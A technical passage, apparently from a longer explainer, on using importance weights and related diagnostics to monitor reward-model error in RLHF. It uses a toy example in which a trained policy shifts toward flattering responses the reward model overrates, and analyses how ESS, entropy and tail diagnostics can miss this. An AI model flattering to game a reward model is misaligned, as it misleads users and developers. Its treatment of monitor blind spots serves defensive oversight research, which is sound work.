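As an alternative to the variance, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the largest weight's share of the total, $\max_i w_i / \sum_i w_i$, averaged over repeated samples, with a cut-off such as 0.01. In RLHF, developers can repeat the sampling if they have kept the labelled policy, because they can draw new responses and compute their weights without human judgments. In the three-type example, the share is typically about $10/n$, so meeting the 0.01 cut-off would take about 1,000 labels.

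Weight entropy is a gentler measure of concentration. Divide each weight by the total to get shares $\tilde w_i$, and compute $H = -\sum_i \tilde w_i \ln \tilde w_i$. Then $e^H$ is another effective number of responses, which equals $n$ for equal weights and 1 when a single response has all the weight. Substituting the definition of the shares gives

$$H = \ln n + \ln \bar w - \frac{\frac1n\sum_i w_i \ln w_i}{\bar w} \;\approx\; \ln n - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

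where $\bar w$ is the mean weight, close to 1 in a large sample, and the average of $w \ln w$ under the labelled policy equals the KL divergence. Entropy is thus related to the KL divergence as ESS is to the chi-squared divergence. The example has a KL divergence of 0.89 nats, so the entropy-based fraction is $e^{-0.89}$, or 0.41, compared with 0.19 for ESS.

These statistics describe only the weights already in the sample. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024, the current version of the 2015 paper) presents a way to estimate what larger weights might still turn up. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. It uses up to a fifth of the sample or $3\sqrt{n}$ weights, whichever is smaller, so with 10,000 labels it uses the top 300. The distribution's shape parameter $k$ describes how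 slowly large weights become rare. Far out in the tail, a weight ten times larger is about $10^{1/k}$ times rarer. That factor is 100 at $k = 0.5$ but only 10 at $k = 1$. The variance is finite if $k$ is below 0.5, and the mean is finite if $k$ is below 1. The method then replaces the largest weights with values typical of the fitted distribution, which makes the estimate more stable.

The estimated shape, $\hat k$, serves as the diagnostic. Vehtari and colleagues consider the estimate reliable if

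$$\hat k < \min\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} n},\; 0.7\right).$$

The first limit comes from how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows. For $k$ clearly above 0.5, the error of the smoothed estimate falls roughly as $n^{-(1-k)}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Keeping this factor to at most a tenth requires at least $10^{1/(1-k)}$ labels, which is 100 at $k = 0.5$, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. The tenth is a rule of thumb that worked well in simulations. The limit of 0.7 applies at any sample size, because above it the bias from smoothing outweighs the random error, which makes the reported standard error too small.

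A policy with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its weights have a ceiling and a finite variance (assuming full support). $\hat k$ still matters, however. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' simulations, the ceiling was about $2 \times 10^{77}$, and 10,000 draws behaved as if there were no ceiling. They also fit the tail of the product of the weight and the quantity being averaged. For the doubly robust correction, that product would be the weight times the reward model error.

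### When the labels miss half of the current policy's output

The table shows these statistics for 20 labels from the three-type example. As before, seven of the responses are detailed and the rest are plain, except for any flattering ones.

| Flattering labels among 20 | Mean weight | ESS fraction | Entropy-based fraction | Largest weight's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 8% |
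| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 34% |
| Large-sample value | 1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0% |

The labelled sample with no flattering responses has by far the best ESS, entropy and largest share, even though such responses make up half of the current policy's output. Its four largest weights are all 0.86, so there is no tail from which to estimate $\hat k$, and that diagnostic misses the problem too. Adding one labelled flattering response makes the doubly robust estimate correct but cuts the ESS fraction from 0.81 to 0.19. A developer who accepted estimates only when ESS was high would keep the worst dataset and reject the one that gives the correct estimate.

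Only the mean weight reveals the gap. When a sample misses a region entirely, the expected mean weight is the current policy's probability of everything outside that region, divided by the labelled policy's probability of the same. Here that is $0.50/0.95$, or about 0.53. If the region is rare under the labelled policy, the denominator is close to 1, so the mean weight falls below 1 by roughly the share of the current policy's output that has no labels.

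Self-normalizing hides this, because dividing by the sum of the weights makes them average 1 by construction. ESS misses it too, since multiplying every weight by the same number leaves ESS unchanged. In the example, the self-normalized estimate of 0.62 is the correct average gold reward for the non-flattering half of the output, but it is presented as the average for all of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, with far too few samples, the self-normalized estimate of the share of outputs with moderate weights is almost certain to be exactly 100%, even when the true share is close to zero. The raw mean weight should therefore be recorded before any normalization.

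The mean weight is still a noisy check. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$, or 0.46 with 20 labels, so a mean of 0.52 is only about one standard deviation below 1. The standard error estimated from the sample is 0.06, which would make the shortfall look far more decisive than it is. A small missing region would also be hard to distinguish from chance, and too many heavily weighted responses of one type can hide the absence of another.

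More labels don't necessarily help. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own proposal, which is easy to adapt to language models. Suppose the labelled policy chooses uniformly among a million responses, and after training, the current policy gives one of them about half the time and the others equally often. With 10,000 labels, there is a 99% chance that none is for the favoured response. Every observed weight is then 0.5, so the ESS and entropy-based fractions are both 1, and the largest share is 0.01%. The KL divergence is only 6.2 nats, so about $e^{6.2} \approx 500$ labels would seem to be enough. The number needed is actually well over a million, because $\ln w$ is far from concentrated around its average.

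Vehtari and colleagues accept that $\hat k$ can also be misleading in such cases, but report that they haven't seen this in their simulations or applications, except with very small samples. That is less reassuring for RLHF, where optimization can make a rare response common.

### Weights on the current policy's own outputs

Chatterjee and Diaconis doubted that their KL threshold would be of much practical use, because analysts usually know too little about the target distribution to calculate it. Developers of language models are in a better position, because they can sample the current policy freely. The average of $\ln w$ over its responses estimates the KL divergence, and the average of $w$ estimates the quantity that determines ESS:

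$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w] = \sum_y \pi\,\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \sum_y \mu\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

In the three-type example, the chance that 20 fresh samples contain no flattery is about one in a million. The average weight will usually be near 5.3, which gives the correct ESS fraction of 0.19 even if the labelled sample has an ESS fraction of 0.81. A fresh sample can still miss responses that the current policy rarely gives, but those responses have little effect on the average gold reward unless their errors are enormous.

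The KL divergence is an average, so it can mislead too. A divergence of 5 nats can come from weights near $e^5$ on all of the current policy's responses, in which case a few thousand labels might be enough. It can also come from weights of $e^{500}$ on 1% of those responses and near 1 on the rest, and no feasible dataset would cover that 1%. The distribution of the weights distinguishes the two cases. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean weight in the labelled sample converges to 1 if and only if $w/n$, the weight divided by the number of labels, becomes negligible for responses drawn from the current policy. In the million-response example, about half of the current policy's outputs have a weight of 500,000, or 50 times the number of labels.

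A related calculation gives a direct test of coverage. The labelled policy's probability of producing a response with a weight of at least $a$ is

$$P_\mu(w \ge a) \le \frac{1}{a}\,P_\pi(w \ge a),$$

so a set of $n$ labelled responses should contain at most $n/a$ of them on average. If $a = 10n$, there is at most a 10% chance that the set contains even one. Developers can therefore count how many of the current policy's outputs have weights above ten times the number of labels. If 30% do, then about 30% of what the model now writes very probably has no labelled counterpart.

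*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) takes the opposite approach and measures how many of the old responses fall where the current policy's outputs typically lie. It too describes a high ESS as necessary but not sufficient. Both approaches need only unlabelled text and the two models' probabilities, so they can show which outputs the old labels offer no evidence about, but not whether the reward model scores those outputs wrongly.

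## Why do importance weights break down on long text?

In the three-type example, no weight exceeded 10, because training had only changed how often the policy chose each type of response. A real response contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and training can change the probability of any of them. The response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so policies that differ slightly on each token can assign very different probabilities to the whole response.

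### A product of token ratios

Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the weight of a response with $T$ tokens is a product too:

$$w(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \ln w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \rho_t.$$

A simple model shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose the log-ratios $\ln\rho_t$ are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. Each ratio must average 1 under the labelled policy, which fixes the mean of $\ln\rho_t$ at $-\sigma^2/2$. Then $\ln w$ is normal with mean $-T\sigma^2/2$ and variance $T\sigma^2$, so

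$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = e^{-T\sigma^2 + 2T\sigma^2} = e^{T\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} \approx e^{-T\sigma^2}.$$

Under the current policy, the mean of $\ln w$ is $+T\sigma^2/2$, which is the KL divergence, $K$. The ESS fraction (the share of the labels that still counts) is therefore $e^{-2K}$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the two policies typically differ by about 10% in a token's probability, for example 0.50 against 0.55.

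| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | ESS fraction | Old labels worth one fresh label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.000000002 | 485 million |

If the weight has to cover both responses in a comparison, the fraction is squared, so pairs of 500-token responses do as badly as single 1,000-token responses.

The collapse does not depend on the normal distribution. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the ratios are independent, and shows that the variance of $w$ is $\prod_t (1+\chi_t^2) - 1$, where $\chi_t^2$ is the average chi-squared divergence between the two policies at position $t$. Even without independence, ESS is limited. In a large sample, the ESS fraction is $1/\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, and since $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln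 w]} = e^K$, the fraction is at most $e^{-K}$. At 5 nats, ESS is therefore at most 0.7% of the number of labels, whatever the pattern of token changes.

The ESS computed from real labels can be much higher than this. In the model at 1,000 tokens, half of $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ comes from weights above $e^{15}$, or about 3 million, and the labelled policy produces such responses less than once in a billion, so no dataset will contain one. Averaging $w$ over the current policy's own responses worked well in the three-type example, but here half of that average comes from 0.08% of the responses, so a few hundred samples would usually greatly underestimate it. The average of $\ln w$ is much easier to estimate. The standard deviation of $\ln w$ is only 3.2 nats per response, so 1,000 fresh responses would give the KL divergence to within about 0.1 nats.

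For the same reason, ESS somewhat exaggerates the shortage of labels. Half of the current policy's responses have weights above $e^5 \approx 150$, and the labelled policy produces such responses about once in 1,300. A set of 10,000 labels would therefore contain about eight of them, which provides some information but not enough for a precise estimate.

### Where real text departs from the model

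Training changes the probabilities of some tokens more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It reports that the next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe, DAPO, and at more than 98% under another, SimpleRL.

A few large changes can lower the ESS fraction as much as many small ones. Suppose that 980 tokens in a response keep their old probabilities, but at the other 20 positions the labelled policy gave two words equal probability and the current policy gives one of them 90% and the other 10%. Each of the 20 positions multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.64, which leaves an ESS fraction of about 0.00005, the same as a thousand small changes in the model. The KL divergence here is 7.4 nats, so the formula $e^{-2K}$ would give a fraction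 of 0.0000004. That is too low because the ratio at any one position can't exceed 1.8.

The normal formula can also be too optimistic. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. In some runs, a frozen copy of the starting model wrote all the responses, so the ratios compare the current policy with the starting one, as a monitor would. On the larger model, the ESS fraction for single tokens fell below one half when the average log-ratio reached −0.15 nats per token, while the formula predicted this only at −0.35. On the smaller model, 11% of tokens had ratios below 0.5, while the formula predicted 28%. Most tokens' probabilities had barely changed, but a few had changed a great deal.

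The ratios aren't independent either, and best-of-n sampling shows how much that can matter. Its weights depend only on a response's rank among the scores, so they never exceed $n$, however long the text. At $n = 60{,}000$, the divergence is about 10 nats, and the independent normal model predicts that it would take 485 million old labels to match one fresh label. The actual figure is 30,000, close to the minimum for any policy at that divergence. Longer text does harm because drift can accumulate over more tokens, so a method that limits the total drift also limits the harm.

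Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the steps then quadruples $K$, and the ESS fraction in the model falls to its fourth power.

For a tenth of the labels' value to survive, $K$ has to stay below about 1.2 nats in the normal model, and below 2.3 nats in the best possible case. Reported runs often go much further:

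- In the runs of Li and colleagues with the frozen sampler, the summed log-ratio of a response grew by about 0.7 nats per training step. After ten steps it would be about 7 nats, and the normal model would make over a million old labels worth one fresh label. These were small models with a high learning rate, so larger models may drift more slowly.
- In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most of the settings for fine-tuning a model after RLHF stayed within 0.3 nats per token. Many may be well below this limit, but a 100-token answer at the limit would have drifted by 30 nats, leaving an ESS fraction of at most $10^{-13}$.
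- At the 3.6 nats or so that the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* may have drifted, the normal model gives an ESS fraction of 0.0007.

The last case is the most worrying for a monitor, because the model's accuracy had already fallen.

### Errors in the ratio itself

So far the token probabilities have been exact. In practice, developers usually generate text with one program, an inference engine tuned for speed, and train the model with another. The two programs round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical model weights. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traced the problem mainly to BF16, a 16-bit format that stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction. FP16 stores 10, and switching to it brought the two programs' probabilities much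 closer together.

Most of the gaps are tiny, but some are large. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the largest gaps in log-probability were close to 1, and the engines disagreed about the most likely next token at one point in a sample sentence. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes single tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling engine and about 0.01 in the training engine, so one such token divides the weight of the whole response by about 40. The other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001.

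Small gaps also add up. When Li and colleagues generated text with an 8-bit version of the model, the difference was about 0.02 nats per token but 8.9 nats over a long response. If a monitor took the new probability from the training engine and the old one from the sampling engine, a typical weight would be wrong by a factor of about 7,000 before training had changed anything.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement as a shift $\varepsilon$ in the token's log-odds. If the training engine gives the token probability $p$, the ratio between the engines is

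$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $q$ is the sampling engine's probability. A shift of 1 barely affects a token with $p = 0.99$, whose ratio is 1.02, but a token with $p = 0.1$ gets a ratio of 2.5. In their mixture-of-experts model, the average squared ratio was above 20, where perfect agreement would give 1. By that measure, a set of single tokens would lose about 95% of its effective size to differences between engines alone.

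Average divergence can miss these errors. In one run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the logged KL estimates stayed close to those of a run whose training and sampling engines matched exactly. The training engine had recomputed the old probabilities, so the KL estimates compared two sets of probabilities from that engine and didn't measure its disagreement with the sampler.

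A monitor can avoid much of this by computing both probabilities with the engine that generates the text. Saving each token's probability when the model writes it, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *FlashREINFORCE*, also helps because a later calculation may give a different number. Saved probabilities are essential if developers update the model while it is still writing. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) makes such updates to save time, so the earlier tokens of a response come from an older policy than the later ones. The probability of such a response is the product of its saved token probabilities, which no single checkpoint can reproduce.

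### Weights built for training

Researchers have worked a lot on stabilizing these weights since 2025, because many reinforcement learning systems now train on responses from a slightly older policy. Those systems use the weights to correct the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, and usually compare policies only a few updates apart. A monitor has to compare policies much further apart.

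A result from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, shows what happens when a method changes the weights. Replacing $w$ by some function $\phi(w)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(w)\,f] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_Q[f], \qquad Q = \frac{\mu\,\phi(w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(w)].$$

The weighted average therefore equals a constant $Z$ times the average of $f$ under a different policy, $Q$. If $f$ is the reward model error, a monitor measures the error on $Q$'s responses, which may be very different from those the current policy writes.

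To compare the methods, suppose that every response in the three-type example has 200 tokens and that the first token determines its type. The two policies assign the same probabilities to every later token, so a flattering response has a ratio of 10 on its first token and 1 on each of the other 199. The true average error on the current policy's responses is −0.35.

| Weighting | Weight on a flattering response | Expected estimate of the error |
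|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.035 |
| Full response weight | 10 | −0.35 |
| Truncation at 8 | 8 | −0.28 |
| Masking above 8 | 0 | 0 |
| *VESPO*'s soft reshaping | 0.0000000002 | about 0 |
| Tempering to an ESS fraction of 0.5 | 5.2 | −0.18 |
| Average of token ratios | 1.05 | −0.037 |
| Length-normalized ratio | 1.01 | −0.035 |
| Cumulative ratio at the last token | 10 | −0.35 |

Truncation lowers any weight above a cap to the cap, while masking drops the response, much as Switch-DR does. Of the truncation and masking methods that Huang and colleagues tested for training on old responses, truncating response weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest. Piché and colleagues used a cap of 5.

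These caps have little effect when most weights are close to 1, but they remove most of the information when the policies are far apart. For 1,000-token responses in the normal model, a cap of 8 reduces the average weight from 1 to 0.28. If the reward model overrated every response by one point, the truncated correction would estimate the error at 0.28 points. Masking weights above 8 would discard responses that make up 82% of the current policy's output.

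Soft reshaping avoids a sudden cut-off. For responses with above-average rewards, Shen and colleagues use $\phi(w) = w^2 e^{3(1-w)}$, which equals 1 at $w = 1$ and falls to 0.02 at $w = 3$. Training stayed stable even when they reused each large batch of responses for 64 successive updates. But the function gives almost no weight to the responses whose probability has risen most, which are the most important ones for a monitor to examine.

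PPO's clip can remove a token's contribution to the gradient, but it doesn't estimate an average reward. Its effect also depends on which policy the ratio is measured from. Li and colleagues ran PPO on responses from the frozen starting model, but measured the ratios from the policy just before each batch. The clip therefore limited movement within each batch, but not the growing distance from the starting model. The KL divergence between the resulting model and a normally trained one was 699 times the divergence between two normally trained models. With their own method, which measured ratios from the sampler's weights and made other corrections, the ratio of divergences was 1.9.

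Tempering is a gentler option that raises every weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. After normalization, $w^\alpha$ is the exact weight for a policy proportional to $\pi^\alpha\mu^{1-\alpha}$, which lies between the labelled policy $\mu$ and the current policy $\pi$. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) sets $\alpha$ for each prompt to the largest value that keeps ESS above a target. With responses from a policy 32 updates old, this gave higher average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks than the four other methods tested.

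In the normal model, tempering changes the ESS fraction to $e^{-\alpha^2 T\sigma^2}$. Keeping it at one half for 1,000-token responses requires $\alpha = 0.26$, so the estimate would describe a policy much closer to the labelled one. The ESS fraction would also stay at one half however far the policy drifted, because $\alpha$ is chosen to keep it there. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues bound the difference in average reward between the intermediate policy and the current one, but the bound grows with the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. They also do not resolve the bias from choosing $\alpha$ on a finite sample.

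Tempering could still be useful if the monitor reports $\alpha$ alongside the estimate. The chosen $\alpha$ shows how far towards the current policy the labels can support an estimate, and estimates at several values of $\alpha$ would show whether the error grows as $\alpha$ increases. In the example, the expected error goes from −0.035 at $\alpha = 0$ to −0.13 at 0.5 and −0.35 at 1. With real data, the labels might support estimates only at small values of $\alpha$, and extrapolating from those to the current policy would be a guess.

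**Token-level ratios.** GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, weights each token by its own ratio $\rho_t$. This avoids multiplying the ratios together, but it corrects only the choice of the next token. The text before that token (the prefix) still follows the old policy's distribution. In the example, the current policy writes flattering openings ten times as often, but every token after the opening has a ratio of 1. Averaging the token ratios gives the whole response a weight of 1.05, so the estimate is almost the same as with no weighting. The ESS of the token ratios would also look excellent, because 199 of every 200 ratios are exactly 1.

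Hu and colleagues show that the error left after correcting only the tokens is at most $A_{\max}T^2\bar\kappa$. Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $A_{\max}$ limits how much the choice of one token can change the expected reward, and $\bar\kappa$ averages, over positions, the largest KL divergence that any prefix can produce. If $A_{\max} = 1$, rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\bar\kappa$ is 0.005, the bound exceeds the range of rewards once a response has 15 tokens. The real error may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees nothing useful for answers of ordinary length. For training, they keep the token ratios and discard any response whose average drift per token is too high, which again removes the responses that a monitor needs to check.

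**Length-normalized ratios.** GSPO, another training algorithm, uses $w^{1/T}$, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This is tempering with $\alpha = 1/T$, so it flattens the weights of longer responses more. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the true weight is 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token one, but the normalized weight is 1.01 for both. Shen and colleagues identify this as a length-dependent bias. When they normalized their own method the same way, training collapsed after about 350 steps.

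The normalized ratio also hides isolated changes. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 40 and the rest are unchanged, the normalized ratio is only 1.004. Tight limits don't solve this. When Hu and colleagues accepted only geometric means between 0.999 and 1.001, they rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. The logarithm of the normalized ratio is a reasonable measure of drift per token, but the ratio can't replace the importance weight in an estimate.

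Zhang and colleagues use cumulative prefix ratios, which multiply the per-token ratios only up to the current token, $\prod_{s \le t}\rho_s$. This corrects the prefix exactly and omits the later ratios, which add variance without correcting anything at position $t$. When the policies are close, the full-sequence weight has about $T/t$ times the variance of the cumulative one, so the first tokens benefit most. The spread of the log cumulative ratio grows as $\sqrt t$, and they widen the clipping limits at the same rate.

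The proof requires a reward signal that depends only on the text so far. In the experiments, every token received the reward of the finished response, so the reward at position $t$ also depended on later text, which still follows the old policy. Human judgments usually cover the finished response too, so a monitor would need the ratio at the last token, which is the full weight with all its variance. The method could help if people judged responses step by step, for example by marking the first error in a proof, because the weight would only need to cover the text up to that point.

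**Control by ESS.** Another approach changes the training, rather than the importance weights, when ESS falls. Huang and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the current ESS fraction to its value on fresh responses, so unreliable batches cause smaller updates. They truncate the importance weights for the gradient but calculate ESS from the untruncated ones, as any monitor should. Li and colleagues copy the current model weights to the sampler when the token-level ESS fraction falls below one half.

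That last rule carries over to monitoring better than any of the modified weights, since developers can use low ESS as a sign that the old labels no longer represent the policy. But the equivalent step for a monitor is collecting new human judgments, which takes far longer than the seconds needed to copy model weights to a sampler. ESS would also fall to the threshold very early on long text. In the normal model, the ESS fraction for whole responses reaches one half at 0.35 nats, and in the frozen-sampler runs the log-ratio of a response grew by twice that much per training step.

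## Can the density ratio be estimated in a smaller space?

Many of the token changes that make importance weights collapse probably have little to do with response quality. If training makes the policy write "however" instead of "but", the weight of the whole response changes, while the reward model's error may stay the same. A monitor could replace each response with a short summary $\phi$, such as its type, its reward model score or an embedding, and compare how often the two policies produce each summary.

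The ratio for a summary is the average full weight among the labelled policy's responses that share it:

$$w_\phi = \frac{\pi(\phi \mid x)}{\mu(\phi \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w \mid \phi, x].$$

Averaging the weights can only reduce their variance. Suppose that responses in the three-type example have 1,000 tokens, and that token changes unrelated to type follow the normal model with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The full weights then have an ESS fraction of about 0.00001, while weights based only on type still have a fraction of 0.19.

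The smaller space can introduce bias, however. If $e = r^* - \hat r$ is the reward model error, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w_\phi\, e] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[w\, e] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(w, e \mid \phi, x)\big].$$

The bias is zero if, among responses with the same summary, those that training made more common have the same average error as the rest. A good summary therefore has to leave out most of the text but keep the features that the reward model misjudges.

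### Ratios from a classifier

It is hard to calculate $w_\phi$ from token probabilities, because a huge number of texts can share one summary. A classifier can estimate it from samples. Developers take equal numbers of responses from the two policies and train the classifier to predict the probability $D$ that a response came from the current one. By Bayes' rule, the best possible prediction is $D = \pi/(\pi+\mu)$, so

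$$w = \frac{D}{1-D}.$$

In the three-type example, the best classifier gives a flattering response a probability of 0.91, which converts to a weight of 10. It gives a plain response 0.25, which converts to 0.33. The method needs only text, so it also works when nobody can compute the old policy's probabilities. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that any reversible transformation of the data leaves the ratio unchanged. A summary isn't reversible, so a classifier that sees only the summary estimates $w_\phi$ instead of $w$. (Some training methods use a similar classifier to keep the policy close to the labelled data.)

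The method breaks down when the policies are easy to tell apart. Suppose a response is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely under the current policy, but the classifier estimates the ratio as $e^{20}$. Its predicted probability is then 0.999999998 instead of 0.99995, which barely changes its training loss. Only a similar response from the labelled policy would reveal the mistake, and at most one in 22,000 of that policy's responses has a true ratio of $e^{10}$ or more.

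*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and reports that it appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. Its simplest demonstration used two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth, and a classifier with a single parameter to learn. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the correct value, and exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly. The KL divergence between these distributions is 13.3 nats, so 20 is not a safe limit. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the cause. As the distributions move apart, the loss becomes flatter around its minimum, so very different ratios fit the data almost equally well.

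Rhodes and his co-authors split the large ratio into a chain of small ones:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}.$$

Each intermediate distribution is close to its neighbours, so each classifier has a hard task and learns an accurate ratio. For continuous data, the intermediate samples can be made by blending pairs of examples, and for discrete data by taking some parts from one example and the rest from another. Mixing two pieces of text this way would produce jumbled sentences. In RLHF, developers can instead sample from the checkpoints they saved between the labelled policy and the current one, which form a more natural chain.

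Later methods train one classifier for the whole chain, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* does, or replace the chain with a continuous path. The path usually requires slow numerical integration, which *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) reduces to a single step. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that every intermediate ratio adds error to the product.

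Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, argue that intermediate steps can't remove the difficulty altogether. Suppose an analyst knows two densities exactly and wants the average of their log-ratio over a third distribution, known only from $N$ samples. If a method's 95% intervals are valid whatever the third distribution is, then at least 60% of the time their width will be no less than the sum of the third distribution's KL divergences from the two densities, minus $2\ln N$. With a sum of 20 nats and 1,000 samples, this minimum width is 6.2 nats, a factor of nearly 500 in the ratio. This is a worst case, and estimates can be much better if the log-ratio is known to stay close to its average.

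For a monitor, the more basic problem is that even a perfect ratio doesn't supply missing labels. The weights for long text in the normal model were exact, yet they left almost no effective sample. Chen and colleagues warn that a ratio model produces an estimate even where there is no data, but that this estimate is an extrapolation.

A bounded ratio doesn't solve this either. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares one distribution with an equal mixture of both, which changes $w$ to $2w/(1+w)$ and keeps it below 2. Using this ratio on old labels would cut the weight on flattery from 10 to 1.8 and the expected correction from −0.35 to −0.06. The ratio would be the correct weight only if half the labels were for responses from the current policy.

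### When the score is enough

Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case, since its weights depend only on how a response's score ranks. Let $u$ be the quantile of a response's score among the labelled policy's responses to the same prompt. If scores are continuous, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ independent quantiles is below $u$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, and since the labelled policy's density is 1, this is also the weight:

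$$w = n\,u^{n-1} \le n, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n_{\text{labels}}} \approx \frac{2n-1}{n^2}.$$

The table compares these weights with those in the normal model for long text.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible weight | ESS fraction | ESS fraction in the normal model at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
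| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 | 0.031 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.000007 |

At $n = 16$, 1,000 old labels give about as much precision as 120 fresh ones. If the reward model is typically off by one point at every score, the correction has a standard error of about 0.09 points.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the matching chi-squared divergence, $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, as an upper bound, because tied scores reduce the divergence. The effect of ties can be large. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the usual KL formula grows without limit while the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), as happens when a prompt has only two equally likely responses. With ties broken at random, no weight exceeds $n$, so ties help a monitor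 that accounts for them.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this kind of reweighting to look for overoptimization. It takes $N$ responses from the original policy, each with a trusted judgment, and ranks them by reward model score. The response ranked $i$th from the bottom has the highest score in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible groups of $n$, and this fraction is its weight. One set of judgments then gives the true reward for every $n$ up to $N$, without new labels or token probabilities. With only one judged response per prompt, developers could estimate that response's quantile by sampling and scoring a few hundred unlabelled responses.

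The ideal KL-regularized policy also has weights that depend only on the score. Since it is proportional to $\mu\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

If the labelled policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the ESS fraction is $e^{-s^2/\beta^2}$. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the average score rises by two points, the KL divergence is 2 nats and the fraction is 0.018. That fraction is no better than under the normal model for tokens at the same KL divergence, but the divergence depends on the spread of the scores rather than the length of the text.

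### Equal scores, different errors

In practice, reinforcement learning changes much more than the distribution of scores. Developers could still score many responses from each policy and weight each response by the ratio of the two score distributions. This one-dimensional ratio is easy to estimate, but using it assumes that responses with the same score have the same average error under both policies.

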